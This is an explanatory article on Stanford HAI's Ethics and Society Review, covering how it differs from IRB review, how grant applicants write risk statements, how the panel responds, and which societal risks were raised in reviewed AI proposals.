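# Stanford's Ethics and Society Review for AI grant applicants

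## Why Stanford reviews research for risks to society before funding it

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a Stanford University process for reviewing proposed research that could harm people outside the laboratory. Researchers who apply for a grant from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of academics from several disciplines responds. HAI releases the money only after the researchers and panel have finished this exchange. The institute works across Stanford's departments and mainly gives small one-year seed grants for speculative ideas and larger Hoffman-Yee grants for teams with several lead investigators. Stanford HAI says it has awarded about $16 million in seed grants since its founding. The review began in 2020 as the Ethics Review Board. By November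 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. The latest call for applications, Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, still requires the statement.

Like other American research universities, Stanford already had a research ethics committee. Federal rules keep that committee from considering the risks that worried the ESR's founders, so they built a second process.

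### Human subjects and human society

An Institutional Review Board (IRB) reviews research for risks to its participants, and can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. IRBs work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation that applies the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report. That report responded to researchers' abuse of individual people, as in the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and the rules that followed concentrate on preventing such harm.

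Research can pose risks to its human subjects, such as volunteers who test a device or patients whose identifiable records the researchers read. It can also pose risks to human society, which fall on people who may never have heard of the study and usually arrive later, once somebody uses the results. *Broadening the Ethical Scope* (Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss, 2022) gives examples from medicine. An insurer could discriminate in coverage using a model that predicts which patients will fall ill. An organization trying to save money could replace its experts with an algorithm meant to assist them.

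Two provisions keep IRBs from reviewing risks to society. The first is the definition of a human subject. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains, uses or generates private information or samples that identify them. Much AI research does neither. It studies an algorithm using an existing dataset, and IRBs such as Stanford's do not consider this human subjects research, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the founders' account of the review's first year.

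Two medical studies illustrate this reasoning. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* tested software that removes identifying details from patient records, and the institutional review board (IRB) of the Medical University of South Carolina classed the study as "Not Human Research." Nobody had interacted with living people to collect data for the project, and the researchers could not readily identify the patients. *Pediatric Cancer Communication on Twitter*, a language-processing study of public posts, needed no IRB approval.

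The other provision applies even when a study does have human subjects. Under Section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an IRB can approve a study only if it finds the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that may result. But it must leave "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" out of the risks it weighs, and the regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues explained in *Science* in July 2024 that the stated purpose is to stop possible long-range risks from blocking beneficial research. They suggest that the clause may also be meant to keep large benefits to society from outweighing harm to participants.

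Bernstein and colleagues conflate the two provisions, quoting the exclusion as if it were part of the definition of human subjects research. The difference matters because an IRB can review a project with human participants and still not examine its risks to society.

In Stanford University's interview with the ESR's founders, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Stanford bioethicist David Magnus, one of the founders, describes a team that was developing wearable robotic devices. The team had considered the dangers to study participants and how to reduce them, but not what would happen after the devices were released, including privacy problems that arise in real-world settings but never in a laboratory.

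Privacy harms can fall on either side of the boundary. Suppose such a device records its surroundings. If the team mishandles a volunteer's recordings, that is a matter for the IRB. If the finished product records its owner's family at home, the IRB has no say, because those people were never subjects of any study. Which review applies depends on who is harmed and when, not on the type of harm. Yet the decisions that could prevent the later harm may well be made during the study, while the team is still choosing sensors and deciding what to store. Debra Satz, another founder, says in the same interview that some bad effects of new technologies depend on design choices that researchers can change.

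The main differences between the two processes, as Bernstein and colleagues lay them out, are these:

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risks it covers | People who take part in a study | Societies, groups within them, and the world |
| What has to wait for it | Data collection and payments to participants | Release of the grant |
| What researchers submit | Procedures and materials for participants | The project's aims, the people it may affect, and steps to reduce harm |
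| Timing | Regular deadlines, for example monthly | Each round of grants |
| Source of its authority | Federal regulation | Agreement with a funder |

### From an email to a pilot

The idea grew out of a failed grant application. Satz, a philosopher and dean of Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, wrote in an email about the rejected proposal that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same proposal, told Stanford University that Satz had put into words an uncertainty he had felt throughout his career. He kept thinking about her comment until he had a plan to attach a review of ethics and societal effects to grant funding.

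He took the plan to Margaret Levi, a political scientist who directed Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. They pitched it to the leaders of HAI, who put them in touch with Magnus because he had long experience with ethics review.

James Landay, a computer scientist and HAI's associate director, thought the institute should review research for risks to society before funding it. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), he explained that HAI had wanted from the start to examine AI's effects on society while a technology was still taking shape, but its only means of getting researchers to do so was telling them it was important. A one-year pilot began in spring 2020. Stanford HAI's commitment was tentative at first, and it wrote in its original instructions to applicants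 that it had "provisionally created" the review board.

### Why the review depends on money

Bernstein and colleagues argue that changing how a whole profession behaves takes rules and incentives that apply to everyone in it, such as peer review for journals and environmental review for construction. Computing, unlike law or medicine, has no widely applied review of this kind. Their case for tying one to grants rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

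Voluntary tools, such as a fairness checklist, a drop-in session with an ethicist or a data sheet describing a training dataset, can help any team that uses them, but the teams that use them tend to be those that already care about ethics. By itself, this is a reason for compulsory review at any stage, including publication, and not specifically before funding.

The case for reviewing research before funding it also depends on timing, because by the time researchers write a paper, they have settled whom to consult, which data and model to use, and how to measure success. In the first-year interviews, one researcher said that the panel's comments could have changed the project, except that they concerned data collection, which was already complete. This is a small piece of evidence for early review, but it also shows that even the funding stage can be too late.

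Reviewing research before funding it also gives Stanford leverage, because researchers need money. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but its researchers often seek grants, and Bernstein and colleagues call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage." The IRB system is a precedent, since it arose from a condition on public funds. Still, this looks like the weakest part of the case for the ESR, because a grant program can withhold only its own grants, and a team with other money need never go through the review. The condition also doesn't entirely eliminate self-selection. A few participants in the evaluation said they had applied to the program because of the review, and the survey could not have reached anyone who stayed away because of it, since it went only to researchers whom HAI wanted to fund.

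The ESR is based on the assumption that researchers will reflect when a funder makes them. Bernstein and colleagues cite warnings that organizations often respond to regulation with measures that are only for show. They hope to avoid this partly because no regulation binds the ESR, so they can change it as they learn. Levi calls it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model." Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to another scarce resource, such as permission to hire interns or permanent staff.

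### Other reviews, and whether the ESR was the first

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to discuss the possible consequences of their research, good and bad. A requirement at a major conference has an advantage over a condition on grants because it applies to everyone who submits a paper, whoever funded the work. However, the research is already finished by the time the paper is submitted.

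In 2013, Microsoft Research introduced an ethics review program that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the program included these risks in its definition of "human subjects," so far more projects need review. A company can do this with research it funds itself because the federal rules cover only federally funded research and studies that support an application to the Food and Drug Administration. Bernstein and colleagues credit Microsoft's program as an inspiration.

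They also describe the ESR as "the first institutional process for considering AI ethics." That claim is hard to accept as it stands given Microsoft's program, and harder given the European Union's. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research program from 2014 to 2020, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review, usually just after the scientific evaluation. In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) studied these reviews in two of the program's flagship schemes, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions and the European Research Council, which fund research in all fields, including information science.

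The steps resembled Stanford's. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues in their own projects. Two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious or complex cases could go on to a fuller assessment. The experts could clear a proposal or attach conditions, and very rarely a proposal failed on ethical grounds. Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 4,936 (58%) received conditional clearance, and in those the experts found more than twice as many issues as the applicants had. For European Research Council grants, about three-quarters of the conditions had to be met before the grant agreement, so that ethics work came before funding, much as it does with HAI's grants.

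Horizon 2020's checklist mostly covered different issues from the ESR. The most common concerned human participants, personal data, animals and work in countries outside the EU. The checklist also had entries for military use and misuse, which go beyond protecting participants, but it had no category for lost jobs or for systems that serve some groups worse than others. Applicants could raise those only under "other." The ESR is more accurately described as new in a narrower sense, because a university made an open question about AI's effects on society a condition of its own grants. In a 2025 editorial in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, four people involved in the ESR (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues) called the European Research Council's process "similar."

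### Should ethics review weigh risks to society at all?

A serious argument for the federal exclusion is that almost any research might eventually harm someone, so a committee free to consider every possible harm could hold up almost anything. The ESR's organizers concede on its Stanford web page that it is "not unreasonable to worry about IRB overreach," but say it would still be wrong to ignore what research may do to the future of work or to the supply of accurate information. That is a good reason for somebody to examine such risks, but it doesn't establish where the examination should stop. In practice, the ESR's panel looks for reasonable steps to reduce a risk and does not expect researchers to eliminate it.

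Disagreement over what counts as a harm may be the bigger problem. In a blog post, Elisa Hurley, executive director of the American research ethics organization PRIM&R, raised the idea of extending Stanford's model to all research. A reader replied that discussion at a PRIM&R meeting had shown that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. The same reader still wanted IRBs to consider consequences, and believed that the Common Rule already lets them. On this view, if IRBs must weigh the importance of the knowledge a study will produce, they could assign negative importance to knowledge whose foreseeable use is to deny people benefits or imprison them.

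Rothstein and colleagues surveyed the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries and found that eight require ethics committees to consider implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States forbids it. But ten of the 13 permit it only because they have no rule against it, and in most countries it is unclear how often committees consider these implications or whether doing so changes any research.

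The dispute intensified in early 2025, when the *American Journal of Bioethics* printed an article by Carolyn Chapman and colleagues alongside fifteen commentaries and an editorial. Chapman and colleagues asked whether the Common Rule needs revision to deal with harm to groups, such as a community that suffers from the findings of a genetic study in which only some of its members took part. They wanted IRBs to consider such harm and researchers to disclose it when seeking consent. One commentary, *Collective Risks and the Social Disvalue of Research* (2025), notes that the Belmont Report had already recognized effects on "society at large."

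The editorial came from Waeiss, Levi, Magnus and the philosopher Leif Wenar, who shared the concern but opposed giving IRBs a larger role. They argued that IRBs are already overworked and undertrained, and that there is still no strong evidence that complying with them protects participants. Nor does consent prevent group harms, since someone who declines to join a study is still exposed if other members of the group agree. They wanted responsibility to rest with researchers, the only people present at every stage, and warned that a larger role for IRBs might encourage researchers to hand it over. The four proposed processes like the ESR instead, and had an interest in the outcome because all of them had worked on it. Some of their objections to IRBs also apply to such processes. They admitted that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of academic labor, and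 that a process on that scale could become a perfunctory "ethics checklist."

In their reply that March, *Wanted, but Elusive*, Chapman and colleagues (2025) said their main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, should be done. The two camps disagree more about who should deal with group harm than about whether it matters, and each proposal would leave some research unreviewed. Stronger IRBs would cover federally funded studies of human subjects across the country, but not algorithm studies that fall outside the definition of human subjects research. A review like Stanford's can cover those studies too, but only where a funder is willing to wait for it.

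## From the applicant's statement to the release of funds

Applicants for Stanford HAI's 2026 seed grants, worth up to $75,000 over one year, had until August 18, 2026 to submit a three-page proposal. Two pages were for the research, including the problem, method, team and a rough budget, and the third was for the ESR statement on risks to society. HAI expected to make about 25 awards and planned to notify the winners in November, after a scientific review and the ESR.

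### Writing the statement

In the earliest rounds, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues thought this defeated the ESR's purpose of reducing harm, because a team that has dismissed a risk has little reason to change its plans. So they began requiring applicants to name ways to reduce the risks and to build those measures into the project.

The template for that year's seed grants, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* (2020), had two parts. In the first, applicants described the most important risks to the society their research targeted, to groups within it that might be especially vulnerable, and to the rest of the world, including other societies the research might affect, for example through abuse of a technology in developing regions.

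In the second part, applicants set out general principles that researchers in their field should follow, and translated them into design decisions for their own project. HAI told them to consider what would happen when others built on their work. If the team lacked expertise or a perspective it needed, they had to explain how they would obtain it. HAI's example was a healthcare algorithm that might be biased against Black people. The principle would be that researchers must audit all such algorithms for risks to under-represented groups, and the design decision would be a plan to collect the data for the audit.

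Asking for a principle as well as a plan makes sense for these risks, because much of the harm would come after other people had taken up the research and the original team no longer controlled it. Those people could at least follow the principle too.

By the time the ESR had worked with more than 70 proposals, its organizers had rearranged the template around individual risks. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggests that applicants describe each risk, give a principle for mitigating it, and explain how the research design applies that principle. One example is a sensing algorithm that employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. The mitigation principle is that the people being sensed should have control, so the researchers commit to a design that runs the algorithm on the user's device and keeps all the data there. They could also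 promise to argue for this design in their papers and talks, using Stanford's reputation to influence other developers.

The newer layout puts a remedy next to each risk, so a missing remedy is easy to see. Under the 2020 version, an applicant could list five risks and then write a page of principles that dealt with only two, and a reader might not notice.

The template has changed again since then. In its letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) described a version in which applicants give the type of risk, the people it could affect and the specific steps they will take. Judging by that description, the general principle is no longer a separate item. Applicants also get questions to think about, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions in use. One team planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are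 toxic realized from the template's examples that somebody could use it to develop poisons.

Some applicants filled their statements with risks that the IRB reviews, such as an assistive robot hurting people in laboratory tests. Stanford now tells applicants to leave these risks out.

The one-page limit was originally a suggestion, and applicants who needed more room could email the organizers. Bernstein and colleagues report that the minimum length ranged from one page to several, depending on the project's topic, size and funding. The limit is now fixed for the seed grants. The organizers never expected a page to cover everything, and they treat the statement as the start of a conversation.

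According to the 2026 call, the process should give teams room "to stop and think" about where their work could lead. HAI's rule on using AI may work against this. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) welcomed the use of AI in writing proposals and made no exception for the ESR page. A chatbot could help an applicant find risks the team had missed, but it can also produce a plausible page of risks and remedies in seconds, without anyone on the team having thought about them.

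### Who reads it

HAI first judges the scientific merit of all the proposals, then sends the ESR only those it would like to fund. The panel therefore doesn't have to read proposals that have no chance of receiving money, although every applicant still has to write a statement.

The arrangement requires HAI to leave time in its schedule for a second review and to estimate how many proposals will come and of what type, so that the ESR can recruit suitable panelists. HAI also has to let the panel contact applicants before they have heard officially about their grants, so an applicant who receives comments from the panel can guess that the proposal has passed merit review.

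For the first year, Bernstein and colleagues brought in panelists from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. Stanford lists seven faculty members for 2021–22: Angèle Christin (communication), Barbara Kiviat (sociology), Emma Brunskill (computer science), Johan Ugander (management science and engineering), Leif Wenar (philosophy), Londa Schiebinger (history) and Nicole Martinez-Martin (biomedical ethics). Two staff members from Stanford's ethics centers, Ashlyn Jaeger and Anne Newman, joined them. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and Satz served as co-chairs and were still co-chairs in November 2024.

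The list covers a wide range of disciplines, but everyone on it worked at Stanford. Bernstein and colleagues call the lack of community members in the process "an obvious limitation." A sociologist may know a lot about how an algorithm could affect poor families, but that knowledge doesn't replace asking them.

The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences originally ran the process day to day. Betsy Rajala was the center's program director at the time. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society's *People* page now lists her as program director for the ESR, and HAI directs applicants' questions about the statement to her.

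### Scores, comments and the meeting

At least two panelists read each proposal together with its ESR statement. One represents the proposal's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and is more likely to know what the technology can do and which changes are feasible. The other brings a complementary perspective and may notice consequences that people in the field take for granted.

Each reader rates their ethical and societal concern about the proposal from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"). They also comment on the ethical challenges and possible harms to society, whether the applicants identified principles or strategies for dealing with them, and whether the applicants included these in the research design. New panelists can prepare by reading past proposals with the ESR's responses, and the chairs hold open video calls for anyone who wants to talk.

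The chairs use the scores to decide which proposals need discussion and which applicants must reply. Applicants never see the scores. In the first-year interviews, one engineering researcher complained that it was hard to tell from the comments how serious the panel thought an issue was. Showing applicants the score would have made that clear, but it might also have made the comments feel more like a grade.

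The whole panel then meets to discuss the most difficult or controversial proposals, usually those with the highest scores. The assigned readers describe each project and their reactions, and their colleagues offer suggestions. By the end of the meeting, the chairs and panelists have decided which proposals to recommend immediately and which need a reply from the applicants. The readers then have a short time to edit their comments before they go out.

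Panelists also use the meeting to work out what their job is. In the first year, they disagreed about how aggressively to point out problems and when to recommend rejection. They also discussed when a flaw in a study's methods is an ethical problem. Sociologists, for example, may see it as one because a badly designed study can mislead policymakers and damage trust in the field. The organizers wanted panelists to act as coaches, but Bernstein and colleagues found that they tended to act as reviewers, a role academics are used to.

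The content of the comments has since shifted somewhat. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 letter, panelists now assess whether the proposed mitigations are appropriate, ask for any details they need to weigh the risks against the benefits, and raise risks that the applicants missed. The letter gives the example of an AI tool that helps clinicians make decisions. The applicants recognize that clinicians might trust it too much, and propose the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" their judgment. The panelists might respond that a principle isn't enough and ask how it will affect the tool's design. They might add that patients with complex conditions need more of a clinician's attention, so overreliance could be especially harmful to them.

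### Replying to the panel

All applicants receive both readers' comments. Some learn at the same time that the ESR will recommend their project, and can discuss the comments further if they want. In the first year, most proposals were recommended at this stage. The other applicants have to respond to the comments.

The first comments are anonymous because the panelists are reviewing colleagues at their own university and might otherwise hold back or damage a working relationship. Anonymity probably protects them less than it seems to, since one of the two readers comes from the applicants' broad field and Stanford has published the names of panelists on the ESR's website. After this first round, the chairs handle all contact with the applicants. They pass each reply to the original readers, collect their opinions and write the answer. The exchange continues by email if the two sides are getting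 closer to agreement; otherwise, the chairs can arrange a meeting.

The applicants' replies become addenda to their original statement, so there is a written record of anything they promise. Stanford University says the panel's feedback and the exchange with applicants take one to two weeks. That is a small part of Stanford HAI's schedule, since in 2025 seed grant applications closed on September 15 and HAI sent out its decisions on December 10.

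### The AI tutoring proposal

One of the larger grants in the first year went through this exchange. Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology wanted to build new AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. Bernstein and colleagues describe three questions from the panel and the team's answers.

In their ESR statement, the researchers promised to design tools that would "force-multiply teachers," and to provide fully autonomous teaching only where there was no human option. The panel first asked what, concretely, would make the system more useful for assisting teachers than for replacing them. The researchers cited research that found teachers to be among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI. They also committed to designing the systems on the assumption that a teacher was in the room with the student.

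The research on teachers' jobs is the kind of reassurance the mitigation requirement was meant to discourage. The design constraint is more useful. Taken literally, it is stricter than the original statement, which allowed teaching without a human. But it is hard to see how it would apply to students who use the system online, and a school could still keep a teacher in every room while giving each teacher more students.

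The panel next asked whether the dataset would include students from diverse backgrounds and how the team would recruit them. If the students came mostly from communities that already had good access to technology and education, the model might be useful mainly to them. The researchers answered that a team member who specialized in inclusive education for marginalized communities would lead this part of the project. They also committed to transfer testing with diverse groups, which means checking whether a system that works for one set of students also works for others.

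The last question was what the system would learn to do. Its designers might reward it for keeping students engaged long-term, expecting this to make it better at helping them. But the system could earn more reward by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway. Students from groups with high dropout rates, often those from poorer families, would then get less help, though they may need it most. This bias could follow from the goal itself, without anyone deliberately programming it.

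The panelists asked how the team would guard against this. The researchers replied that finding out was one of the goals of their research, and committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout the project. This is the vaguest of the three answers, because the team said whom it would consult but didn't commit to changing the reward or to a test the system must pass. But a team that is still studying a problem can't be expected to have solved it before receiving the grant.

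The panel passed the proposal once it was satisfied that the researchers had answered its questions and committed to specific mitigations. The case suggests that the panel requires a credible plan for each risk, but not proof that the plan will work. Bernstein and colleagues admit that they have not settled how much mitigation is enough.

### Who decides, and what happens afterward

The panel can clear a proposal, return it with comments, ask to talk with the applicants or, in rare cases, recommend that HAI not fund it. Bernstein and colleagues describe a negative recommendation as a last resort if repeated exchanges fail to produce a workable plan. Even then, the panel can't refuse the grant, because HAI wanted to keep the final decision. If the applicants and the panel can't agree, the case goes to HAI's executive leadership. No disagreement got that far in the first year, because the panel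 eventually supported every proposal it reviewed.

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) write in the journal version of *Ethics and Society Review* that researchers cannot receive the money until they "complete" the process. Completing it doesn't necessarily mean winning the panel's approval, so HAI could, in principle, fund a project despite the panel's objections.

Accounts of the panel's influence differ. Levi told Stanford HAI in 2021 that the ESR raises questions and "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher." In June 2023, the student newspaper The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR was not meant to determine whether a proposal should receive funding. But HAI's 2025 and 2026 calls both listed the ESR's recommendations among the seven criteria for selecting seed grants. The 2024 letter also describes a larger role for the ESR than Levi did. If no reasonable mitigation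 is sufficient for the level of risk, the ESR discusses with the team why it believes the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder.

These accounts are compatible if the panel only advises and HAI takes the advice seriously. Still, an applicant whose grant may depend on the panel's opinion has less freedom than Levi's remark suggests. HAI doesn't say how it weights its criteria, so applicants can't know how much a critical recommendation would hurt their chances.

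When the process is complete, the ESR sends HAI its recommendation and HAI releases the funds. Bernstein and colleagues also planned a yearly check through researchers' progress reports to their funder. They were arranging with HAI to request a short update on whether the project had changed in ways that called for another conversation.

A yearly check comes late for seed grants, because the project lasts one year and the researchers' only required report is due thirty days after it ends. Stanford HAI asks that the report cover findings, impact, future plans and a list of publications, talks and further grant applications, but does not mention the commitments the team made to the panel.

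The larger grants give HAI a better opportunity to check on teams. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* (2026), each winning team can receive up to $500,000 for the first year and then compete for up to $2 million more over the next two. To compete, teams submit a progress report, present at a public symposium and have a private interview with a selection committee. The committee could use the interview to ask whether a team had kept its promises, while HAI still had money to withhold.

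## The risks that applicants and reviewers raise

After the ESR's first year, Bernstein and colleagues went through the 35 seed grant proposals that had reached the panel and recorded which risks the applicants had named and which the panelists had added. They sorted the risks into 14 themes, some of which are easy to confuse.

### The main categories

Representativeness concerns whether a project's data, participants and intended users include the groups the research will affect. A study of student wellbeing would be unrepresentative if it left out international or low-income students.

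Exclusion from design, which the ESR calls "diverse design and deployment," concerns who has a say in what the team builds. For example, researchers might design a fairer way to assign children to schools without consulting parents whom earlier systems disadvantaged. A team can collect data from every group and still make this mistake. In its template for applicants, Stanford suggests fixing a gap in the data by recruiting low-income people, and a gap in the design process by bringing in a co-investigator with relevant expertise or holding discussions with the people affected.

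Harm to subgroups affects a particular part of the population once the research is in use, such as poorer people who face technical barriers to using an AI system. Unrepresentative data can cause this harm, but a system trained on perfectly balanced data can cause it too. Harm to society in general is a separate theme, though the border between the two is vague. Bernstein and colleagues give job losses from automation as an example of harm to society, while the template lists teachers' job losses under harm to subgroups.

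Dual use means deliberately using a technology for harm, as when an authoritarian government uses it for mass surveillance. Magnus said in *How to regulate AI?* (Slack, 2023) that this was potentially an even bigger problem in AI than in synthetic biology, where it had already received a lot of attention. Tool or user error occurs without bad intentions, when the software malfunctions or a person misreads its output and makes a bad decision.

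### Coding the first year's proposals

One of the ESR paper's authors read all the statements and panel comments and drew the 14 themes from them, instead of starting with a fixed list. A second author independently coded a subset to see whether the results matched.

The two coders measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. It is calculated as (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1. The correction matters most for rare themes. If two coders each assigned a theme to 10% of statements at random, they would still agree on 82% of statements, mostly because both had left it out, but kappa would be 0. Bernstein and colleagues report a mean of 0.96 across the themes, with a range of 0.83 to 1. These very high scores mean that two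 people who knew the project well could apply the categories consistently, but not that outsiders would have chosen the same categories.

The coders classified risks as the applicants described them. For example, one statement said that a facial recognition system might make mistakes and proposed letting users report them. The coders recorded this as tool or user error. They would have added harm to subgroups only if the applicants had discussed whether the system misidentified some groups more often than others. The counts therefore include only the risks that applicants described, and could omit serious ones.

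| Theme | Applicants named it | Panel raised it as a new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Exclusion from design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to subgroups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Research transparency | 3 | 0 |
| Accountability | 2 | 2 |
| Tool or user error | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |
| Concerns about a collaborator | 1 | 1 |
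| Methods and merit | 1 | 2 |
| Using public data without its creators' knowledge | 0 | 2 |

Applicants most often raised representativeness, while the panel most often added harm to subgroups. These counts don't necessarily show what each group cared about most, because the coders assigned a theme to a panelist's comment only when it raised an issue that the applicants had not. The more often applicants named a risk, the fewer chances the panel had to add it.

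As a rough calculation, suppose the panel added a theme only to proposals whose applicants had not mentioned it. Applicants named representativeness in 18 of the 35 proposals, and the panel added it to 6 of the other 17, or 35%. The figures are 36% for exclusion from design, 32% for dual use and 39% for harm to subgroups. The panel would then have been about equally likely to raise any of the four themes where applicants had left it out. Bernstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that panelists had less need to bring up representativeness because so many applicants already had.

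Only seven statements mentioned harm to subgroups, even though the 2020 instructions specifically asked about vulnerable groups. The strict coding rule may be part of the reason. Applicants may also find it easier to see a gap in a dataset they work with every day than to predict who will lose out after the project succeeds.

Fourteen statements mistakenly raised matters for the IRB, such as participants' consent and the security of their data. Panelists also often asked about consent or data privacy when the applicants had correctly left them out. The count for privacy is low partly because the coders put the privacy of study participants in the IRB category and some fears of surveillance under dual use.

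### What the panel added

Panelists raised at least one new risk on 26 of the 35 proposals. They also pressed applicants to think further about risks already in the statement (22), proposed specific mitigations (6), pointed to earlier research on an issue (4) and suggested a collaborator (2). In nine cases a panelist had nothing to add, but the other reader of the same proposal always did. One panelist thought a statement was thorough enough to serve as a model for future applicants.

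Many researchers get no comments at all on what they write about risks. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyzed checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and found that authors often skipped the question about risks or gave a superficial answer, such as saying their work had none.

The panel raised new risks in 26 proposals, which is good evidence that outside readers notice things a team has missed. It is weaker evidence that the projects became safer, because the panel cleared 18 of the 26 without asking for a reply, and those applicants were free to do nothing about the new risks. The panel may have judged these risks too small to justify another round, but in that case the number of new risks is a poor measure of how much the review mattered.

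Panelists were also much better at finding problems than at supplying remedies (26 versus 6), which fits the organizers' view that panelists acted more like reviewers than coaches. One practical reason is that a historian, for example, can see how a government might abuse a sensor without knowing how to redesign it. The ESR expects applicants to work out the remedies, and some of them wanted more help.

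### The 2024 percentages

The ESR's staff went on coding proposals and panel comments after the first year. In its November 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI gave these figures for the institute's research projects:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in training data or in a tool's outputs | 80% |
| Motivated misuse | 61% |
| Worsened inequities | 60% |
| Erosion of privacy | 45% |
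| Errors by the tool or model, including malfunctions | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities from design and use | 26% |
| User error | 23% |

Several of these risks can arise in one project, such as a team's plan to build an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers. Insurers could use the results to deny claims (motivated misuse). Cancer treatment and outcomes already differ by race and income, and panelists worried that a model could learn those differences (bias) and lead to decisions that widened them (worsened inequities). Stanford HAI argues from such cases that reviewers should consider the setting where people will use a technology, because the same tool raises different problems in a hospital than in a school.

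These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2020 counts of applicants' statements, because the letter's figures draw on panel comments as well as proposals. In 2020, applicants named dual use in 10 of 35 statements, or 29%, against 61% in the letter. Adding the panel's eight new cases brings the 2020 count to as many as 18 proposals, or 51%, which removes most of the apparent rise in concern about misuse. The same sum for exclusion from design gives up to 60% in 2020, against 26% in the letter. Concern about excluding people could have fallen that far, but a change in definition seems at least as likely.

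The categories changed. "Bias" is broader than representativeness because it covers a model's outputs as well as gaps in its data. Tool or user error is now two categories. Biased datasets can worsen inequities, so one flaw might count under two categories. Stanford HAI doesn't say how many projects the percentages are based on or how it combined what applicants wrote with what panelists added. The letter describes five years of reviews, so the percentages don't describe 2024 alone.

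Even if the categories had been identical, the ESR itself would have affected the results. After the first year, it gave applicants a list of common risks and suggested that they consider each one. More applicants would then be expected to mention dual use, whether or not their projects had become more dangerous. The 2024 figures are best read as a rough ranking of the risks raised in these reviews, with bias by far the most common.

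### Satellite images and stress sensors

Dual use is the hardest common risk for a research team to reduce because the harm depends on what other people do. Stanford HAI concedes in its letter that misuse is often difficult to prevent once a technology has left the lab. Two first-year seed grants show what applicants offered and what the panel accepted.

In one proposal, researchers in earth science and computer science planned models that would interpret satellite images and similar data for sustainability projects. They warned that military and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, and that the models might work less well in some parts of the world than in others. They promised to address the second risk by testing the models globally, with a particular focus on Africa, because similar models had concentrated on America.

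On surveillance, the applicants argued that states that might misuse their models could already collect enough data to train their own, so the project added little danger. They also promised to work only on sustainability applications. The panelists replied that naming a malicious use "does not carry teeth," and that the applicants were assuming malicious actors would find other datasets more attractive. The panelists liked the idea of a paired "forensic model." They also suggested gathering data on how people in each area were currently surveyed and how the new models might change this, but didn't ask for a reply.

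None of this could prevent misuse. The promise to stick to sustainability binds only the team, so anyone else who obtained the models could ignore it. A forensic model would presumably help to trace abuse after it happened. The applicants' best defense is that the project added little danger, which is fair if true. A wealthy state probably doesn't need help from a project funded by a seed grant, but a poorer government or a private company might, and the applicants' argument doesn't cover them. The promise about Africa is much firmer, because the team can run those tests itself and anyone can check whether it did.

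The other grant went to researchers in medicine and electrical engineering who wanted to detect stress at work without invasive equipment. They recognized that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology to watch people. In response, they wrote only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously, and offered no principle or design feature.

This time the panel required a response. It asked for specific design features, and one panelist pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants their own stress results. The researchers met the ESR chair responsible for the proposal, then sent a reply that explained how they would protect the study's data but still didn't cover what would happen after somebody commercialized the technology. Finally, they committed to explaining in every paper from the project how their design protected privacy and why that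 mattered. The panel considered this commitment and the conversations appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended the grant.

The exchange turned a vague statement into a public commitment, which is progress. The commitment could influence engineers who want to protect privacy and need an example to follow. But an employer who wants to monitor staff has no reason to follow a recommendation in a research paper. Processing the data on the worker's own device, as the ESR's later template suggests for sensing projects, would make it harder to monitor workers secretly with the team's version. A manager could still demand to see the screen, and another company could build a version that sends everything to the employer. If a stress sensor is made for the workplace, an employer may be able to misuse it without repurposing it.

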